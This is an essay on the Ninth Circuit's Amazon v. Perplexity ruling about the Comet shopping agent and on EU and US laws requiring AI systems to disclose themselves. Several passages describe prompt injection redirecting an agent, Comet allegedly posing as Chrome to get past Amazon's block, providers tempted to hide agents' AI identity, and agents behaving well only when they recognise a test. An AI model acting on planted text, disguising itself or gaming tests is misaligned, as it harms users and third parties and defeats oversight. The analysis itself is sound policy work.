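Amazon argues that Maria can consent for herself but not on Amazon's behalf. Amazon owns the servers, and she agreed to its Conditions of Use when she opened her account. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

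The comparison fits "Buy with Pro" well, because Perplexity stood between Amazon and the customer and placed orders through its own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because Maria remains Amazon's customer and Amazon has her address, payment details and order history. Comet is closer to a colleague who orders the kettle on Maria's laptop while she tells him what she wants.

The security argument has more support than the ruling might suggest. Kaba cited reports that a single click could let attackers use Comet to steal data, and that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the fake site and ask its user for bank details. He also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that users' credentials stay on their own devices. But Comet sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers,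 and these can include account pages that show a home address and past orders.

The panel found that Amazon had too little evidence of harm to justify an injunction, but it did not find that Comet is safe. If planted text redirected an agent using Maria's ordinary login, the agent could change her delivery address as easily as buy a kettle. A narrower credential would reduce that risk, but only the shop can issue one.

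Amazon says it can't monitor agents, or raise problems with their developers, unless the agents identify themselves. This would be a modest request if Amazon wanted the information only for its records, but Amazon also said that the user-agent string would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to withhold it. A shop would have a stronger claim to honest identification if it promised not to refuse agents for being agents.

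The publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) supported Amazon on this point, arguing in its brief that a bot doesn't have authorization when it gets access by misidentifying itself. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide whether that was right, because authorization would matter only if Perplexity had accessed Amazon. The court therefore didn't approve of Comet posing as Chrome.

### Perplexity, the EFF and the ACLU on the choice of tool

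Perplexity argued on appeal that Chesney's reading would let internet platforms use criminal law against competing software that their own users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Amazon does compete in this market, with an AI shopping assistant called Rufus and a "Buy For Me" tool that shops across other brands. Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads than about making shopping easier. An agent that goes straight to a product hurts a store that sells advertising, because it skips the ads a shopper would otherwise see.

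Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Firefox maker Mozilla and others filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The brief argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers, and the panel said the EFF had described the system most clearly. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the anti-hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

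Their argument is strong when the only issue is whether a customer may use software in her own account. If a site could turn its terms of use into criminal law, it could also outlaw screen readers, password managers or ad blockers. The argument is weaker when an agent's activity affects other people, as when bots hold seats that fans want. Even then, a limit on each account would address the problem better than a hacking charge against the browser's maker.

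### What the ruling leaves open

The panel was reviewing an early order on a limited record, and decided only how two laws probably apply to one product. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The law firm ZwillGen points out that the panel didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

The outcome could differ for an agent with another design:

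| How the agent works | What contacts Amazon | Does the developer "access" Amazon? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, as the court described it | Maria's computer | Probably not |
| An agent on the developer's servers, signed in as Maria | The developer's servers | Open, and more likely |
| An agent on Maria's computer that acts with much less direction from her | Maria's computer | Open |

In the first two rows, Amazon could receive the same order from the same account with the same permission from Maria. The difference between the rows has little to do with the risk to Amazon, but it may determine whether the developer has broken an anti-hacking law. That possibility gives developers a legal reason to run agents on their users' computers, even if some agents would be easier to secure in one place under the developer's control.

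Greater autonomy raises Hinderaker's question about intent. Suppose planted text on a product page gets Maria's agent to break into the system of a company she has never heard of. She didn't intend that, the agent isn't a person, and the developer's servers never contacted the company. On the panel's reasoning, the CFAA might apply only to whoever planted the text, who may be impossible to find. The company could still sue Maria or the developer for negligence, and the panel said it wasn't deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort.

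Amazon's most immediate alternative is contract law. In a footnote, the panel said its decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". In *hiQ*, a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, even though hiQ had earlier won its argument about the CFAA. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

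*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Two statutes probably don't reach one kind of agent. If a developer released an update to get around a ticket seller's purchase controls, as Perplexity allegedly did with Amazon's block, the ruling wouldn't settle whether that was legal under the BOTS Act, which is a separate law.

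### The customer's exposure

Once the court has named Maria as the person who accessed Amazon, she is Amazon's natural target. She accepted its terms, and it can close her account or sue her for breaking them. HaystackID reports that Mike Masnick of Techdirt expects frustrated platforms to pursue users, as record companies once pursued people who shared music. Most shops would probably rather block an agent than sue the customer who sent it, but a customer who loses her account may also lose her order history and stored payments.

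Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, compares it with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a software company. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. If the user of a tool is always the one acting, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Alternatively, the case may show that Amazon can still win on other legal grounds. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a developer does for its users, and to disagree about when that makes the developer the one acting.

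Proving what happened could also be difficult. In a dispute over the kettle, the important evidence would be what Maria asked for and what the agent did. She may be able to export her conversation with it, but other records may be on the developer's servers. If Amazon sued only Maria, the developer wouldn't be a party to the case. HaystackID points out that the developer could keep deleting records on its normal schedule unless a court order or subpoena stopped it. A delegation record held by the shop would help, but Comet's requests didn't supply one.

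### Amazon's response

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems, and are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex (2026). It also argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's factual findings and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

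Ten days later, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon raised familiar objections, saying that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

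The Ninth Circuit decided who had accessed Amazon and did not require Amazon to let Muse in. A shop may still look for AI agents and turn them away, but for now it probably can't use the CFAA against the maker of an agent that works like Comet and gets past the block.

On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to Constantin, Amazon alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. Amazon will have to prove that in the district court, where its original claims also continue. The appeal depended on what Perplexity's servers do, so new evidence about them could change the conclusion about who accessed Amazon.

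## Laws that require AI systems to disclose themselves

Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself to a shop's computers. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have created a different duty, which requires AI systems, or the people who offer or use them, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Whether this duty means that websites must work out which of their visitors are AI depends on who owes it and to whom.

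### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty also covers free products, open-source systems, foreign companies that sell in the EU, and companies that build a chatbot for their own use.

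The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". Deployers have other duties, such as labelling deepfakes, but Article 50(1) doesn't bind them or Maria, who uses her agent in private life. The provider must make the agent disclose itself no matter who uses it, so Maria shouldn't be able to switch the disclosure off.

The duty applies when four conditions hold:

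1. The system is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply isn't.
2. It is meant to interact, with each side able to respond to the other. A spam filter doesn't do this.
3. The interaction is direct. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, then checks it and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with the employee.
4. The other party is a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine.

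Each new person must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the system. The Commission thinks a single prominent notice is usually enough, but it expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions that people may become attached to. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't sufficient, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

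There are two exceptions. The first applies when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission would limit this to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. The second exception lets the authorities use undisclosed AI to investigate crimes if a law authorizes it. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still has to disclose that it is an AI.

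A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000.

The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. In July the Commission approved only a draft, which would apply once formally adopted in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The page, last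 updated on 5 November, doesn't give the date of adoption.

### What an AI agent has to disclose

The European Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Article 50(1) of the AI Act mentions only the first disclosure. The Commission justifies adding the second by the need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability, but a provider that objected to naming the principal could argue in court that the Act doesn't require it.

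It is also unclear how much an agent would have to reveal. In an online marketplace where people trade under usernames, "I'm an AI acting for the holder of this account" might be enough, because the seller could still find out through the marketplace who was responsible.

A provider often can't predict who or what an agent will interact with. A message to a company may reach a person, another AI agent or a simple script. The Commission says such an agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever a person is reasonably likely to be on the other end. It should also tell its own user at key steps, such as when the user authorizes an action.

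The duty doesn't cover calls between machines if their output isn't intended to reach a person. Article 50(2) of the Act separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The Commission says this rule doesn't cover a web request or a click in a browser either.

The guidelines give examples of how agents can disclose themselves, including an email with an AI label at the top, a voice assistant that introduces itself as AI, and credentials that let others verify the agent's identity. Verification matters because anyone can claim in an email to be acting for someone else. The EU's Digital Identity Wallets could provide such credentials, since they can store electronic proof of who an agent is and what it may do.

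A credential that only software can read doesn't satisfy Article 50(1) by itself. A delegation token that names both the agent and its principal contains the right facts, but a hotel clerk who gets an email from the agent never sees the token. The clerk's email program would have to check the token and display the result, or the agent would have to put the same information in the message.

### State laws in the US

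American states began earlier and have taken more varied approaches. Two law firm articles, DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) and Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, summarise the main laws. Some cover ordinary commerce, while others cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user.

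| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must disclose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Using a bot in a commercial transaction with intent to mislead | Whoever uses the bot | None of its own; general consumer law |
| Maine, since September 2025 | A bot that consumers may take for a human | Anyone using it in trade with consumers | State law on unfair trade practices |
| Utah, as amended in May 2025 | A consumer clearly asks, or the service is high-risk | The business or regulated professional | Penalties, with a safe harbour for continuous disclosure |
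| California, since January 2026 | A companion chatbot that users may take for a human | Whoever offers it to the public | Lawsuits by people it injures |
| Washington, from 1 January 2027 | Any conversation with a companion chatbot | Whoever offers it to the public | State consumer law, including private lawsuits |
| Oregon, from 1 January 2027 | A companion chatbot that users may take for a human | Whoever offers it to the public | Lawsuits by users who suffer a loss |

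How much these laws protect people depends heavily on what triggers them. California's 2018 law applies only if a bot's user meant to mislead the other person about the bot's identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and encourage a transaction. DLA Piper notes that this may often be hard to prove. In Maine, by contrast, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anybody was misled or harmed.

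Utah's general rule requires disclosure only if a consumer asks a "clear and unambiguous" question, so it does little for people who don't suspect they are talking to a bot. Regulated professionals, however, must disclose without being asked when they use AI in higher-risk dealings, such as those involving health, financial or legal services.

The companion laws require more frequent notices. Washington's law requires one at the start of a conversation and another every three hours, or every hour if the user is a minor. According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), these laws place this duty on the organisation that makes the chatbot available, even if another company built the underlying model.

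In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026. They listed the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as in force and expected the other nine to take effect in 2027, though Wiley gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut's. Maine, Utah and New Jersey aren't among the twelve but have disclosure laws for commerce, which brings the total to at least 15 states.

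Other counts differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that enacted such laws in 2026 alone. That can't be quite the same list, because California and New York passed theirs in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

States are also moving from requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI to banning them from pretending to be human. A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 bars chatbots from doing so when they talk to children, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state's attorney general can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down.

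General consumer protection laws can require disclosure even where no AI-specific law does. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a business often has to disclose that it is using a chatbot if customers wouldn't expect one and knowing about it is likely to affect what they buy. State consumer laws work in much the same way.

### One agent, four acts

Suppose Maria is going to a concert in Vienna. The company that supplies her AI agent also sells it in the EU, so Article 50(1) applies to the company. The agent finds her a hotel room and then tries to buy a second concert ticket for a friend.

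| What the agent does | Who is at the other end | Does Article 50(1) require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a hotel's page of room prices | A web server | No |
| Books and pays through the hotel's automated system | Booking software | Not to the hotel, but to Maria |
| Emails the hotel to ask for an early check-in | A clerk | Yes |
| Negotiates for a ticket in an online chat | A private seller | Yes |

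When the agent requests a page from the hotel's website, a server sends it and no person takes part. The hotel may want to know that the visitor is an AI, but Article 50(1) protects people in conversations, not the owners of servers.

The disclosure duty doesn't depend on how serious the act is, so it is the same for buying a room as for reading a page. If software takes the booking and nobody at the hotel deals with the agent, Article 50(1) doesn't entitle the hotel to a notice. Maria is entitled to one because she is a person interacting with the agent. The Commission also wants agents to disclose themselves when they ask their users for authorization.

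The booking form might include a box for special requests. If the agent writes "a quiet room, please" and a clerk replies, the agent is interacting with a person. The provider could have foreseen this, so the agent should say in the box that it is an AI.

**The email.** The clerk is a natural person, and the guidelines expressly cover people who represent a legal entity. The agent should therefore state in the email that an AI wrote it and is acting for Maria. If the agent only drafts the email and Maria reads and sends it, the clerk is dealing with Maria and the duty doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the duty applies if she clicks "send" without reading. The Commission exempts messages that a person has "properly reviewed", but says the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty. If Maria approved the email mechanically, as her hundredth approval of the day, that should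 not count as proper review.

The private seller in the chat is the person most likely to assume that the buyer is human. The agent has to disclose itself no later than its first message. This applies whatever the size of the deal, and even though Maria and the seller are both private individuals, because the duty falls on the company that supplied the agent.

The US laws would cover few of these acts because they are aimed mainly at businesses whose chatbots talk to consumers, and here the consumer is the one using the bot. Maine's law and Utah's general rule protect consumers, and a hotel clerk at work isn't a consumer. Maria probably isn't engaged in trade when she buys a single ticket from a private seller, so Maine's law is unlikely to apply to the chat either.

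California's 2018 law protects any person in a commercial transaction, but only if whoever uses the bot intends to deceive. New Jersey's law covers anyone who uses a bot to communicate with a person about a sale of merchandise. If a court applied it to a private buyer and treated a concert ticket as merchandise, Maria would have to make the disclosure, rather than the agent's supplier. She might not know how to make the agent comply.

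Eichen and Leong report that the broadest companion-chatbot laws, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. Even these laws probably don't cover an agent that talks to people only to book rooms.

### Whether disclosure requires a site to classify visitors

Article 50(1) requires the supplier of Maria's agent to know that its product is an AI. The supplier already knows this, so it doesn't have to infer it from mouse movements or browser data. The hotel doesn't have to know anything about the agent, and it breaks no disclosure rule by taking the booking without asking whether a human or an AI made it.

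The European Commission similarly says that those who only receive AI-generated content, or only pass it on, aren't deployers. It "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve AI labels and help people detect AI-generated material, but this is advice, and it concerns content rather than the platforms' visitors.

The Act's detection duty may explain some of the confusion. Article 50(2) requires providers to give others a way to detect the marks they put in their own output. A company that makes an image generator, for example, has to help others recognise the images it generates. The article doesn't require websites to examine the people and agents that visit them.

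If the hotel runs a chatbot, it also has a duty to disclose, which it can meet without working out whether each visitor is human. The chatbot can tell every visitor that it is an AI. The notice is unnecessary if the visitor is Maria's agent, but it does no harm. Her agent can likewise disclose itself whenever a person might be reading.

The disclosure law leaves the hotel free to adopt or reject actor-neutral authorization. After reading the agent's email, the hotel can apply the same early check-in rule that it applies to human guests. It can also refuse to deal with AI agents, since Article 50(1) gives them no right to service.

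Some of the US laws force companies to classify users by age. An operator that must remind minors every hour and adults every three hours needs some idea of who is a minor. New York's new law goes further and requires chatbot providers to verify users' ages by several methods, at least one of which can't rely on government ID, according to LaCasse. These checks raise the same problems of privacy and error as tests of whether a user is human, but they arise from special protections for children rather than from the duty to disclose an AI.

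Disclosure can become a way of classifying actors as human or AI, even if no law requires that. A cautious provider might attach an "AI agent" label to everything its agent sends, including page requests that only servers receive. Every site the agent visits could then use the label to refuse it access. The provider can avoid this by putting the notice only in messages that people read.

### Enforcement without a detector at every site

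A harder objection is that the law still needs detectors, because somebody has to catch the agents that don't disclose themselves. If the private seller never suspects that the buyer is an AI, she won't complain, and no regulator will hear about the case.

Regulators have a simpler way to check known products. They can use an agent themselves, have it contact people who work for the regulator, and see whether it discloses that it is an AI. They don't need a detector because they already know what the agent is. Companies use mystery shoppers to check their own staff in much the same way. Repeating the test makes it more likely to catch occasional failures. An agent that fails to disclose itself in 5% of conversations would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60 independent tests. A dishonest provider could make the agent behave well when it recognises a test, so investigators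 would have to make their conversations look ordinary.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products comply. The authority can also open an investigation on its own initiative. In the US, the newer AI companion laws allow private lawsuits in addition to enforcement by state attorneys general.

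Disclosure laws don't work well for an agent that a regulator can't identify. Someone might build one at home from free components, and the makers of those components owe no duty under Article 50 if the components aren't AI systems themselves. A fraudster could run one from a country that doesn't enforce European fines. Investigators or the marketplaces where these agents operate may well have to detect them.

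But investigators have more time and evidence for detection than a website does when a visitor arrives. They can spend weeks on one suspicious account, demand records from the marketplace and listen to the account holder's explanation. A website has to decide in seconds, and often turns the visitor away if it gets the answer wrong. Even if enforcement needs a detector, that doesn't mean the detector should decide who may buy a ticket.

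### The incentive to hide

Disclosure can also put an honest agent at a disadvantage. If sellers or sites refuse agents that identify themselves, agents that don't will get more done, and users will prefer them. Amazon, for example, wanted Comet to identify itself partly so that Amazon could block it.

A simple model shows when hiding pays. Let *v* be the value of completing a task, *r* the chance that the other party refuses an agent that discloses itself, *q* the chance that an authority later catches an agent that hides, and *F* the penalty. Assume that a hidden agent always completes the task. Then hiding pays if

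r × v > q × F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a booking is worth $10 and 40% of sellers refuse agents that disclose themselves. Disclosure then costs $4 on average. If an authority catches one undisclosed agent in 1,000 and the penalty is $2,000, hiding costs only $2 on average. To make hiding cost more than disclosure, the authority would have to more than double either the chance of catching an agent or the penalty. Disclosure would also be the less costly choice if only 10% of sellers refused, because it would then cost $1.

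Refusing AI agents therefore makes the disclosure duty harder to enforce. A seller that applies the same limits to everyone gives agents less reason to lie to its staff, so regulators can get more compliance from the same fines.

The effect is stronger for silent page requests, because Article 50(1) doesn't require disclosure there and so sets no penalty for hiding. Any chance that a site will refuse an agent that identifies itself then makes hiding worthwhile, unless a contract or another law penalizes it. A site that wants agents to identify themselves voluntarily has to offer them something for it, such as more reliable access, or at least not treat them worse.

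The incentive to hide that an agent is AI is harder to remove when the other party is a person. The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they are told. The private seller might decide to end the chat because she doesn't want to haggle with software that never gets tired. Agents will sometimes lose a deal because they disclosed that they are AI, and a provider will be tempted to stop them from disclosing it. In those conversations, the law has to rely on testing and fines because it can't require the seller to ignore the disclosure.
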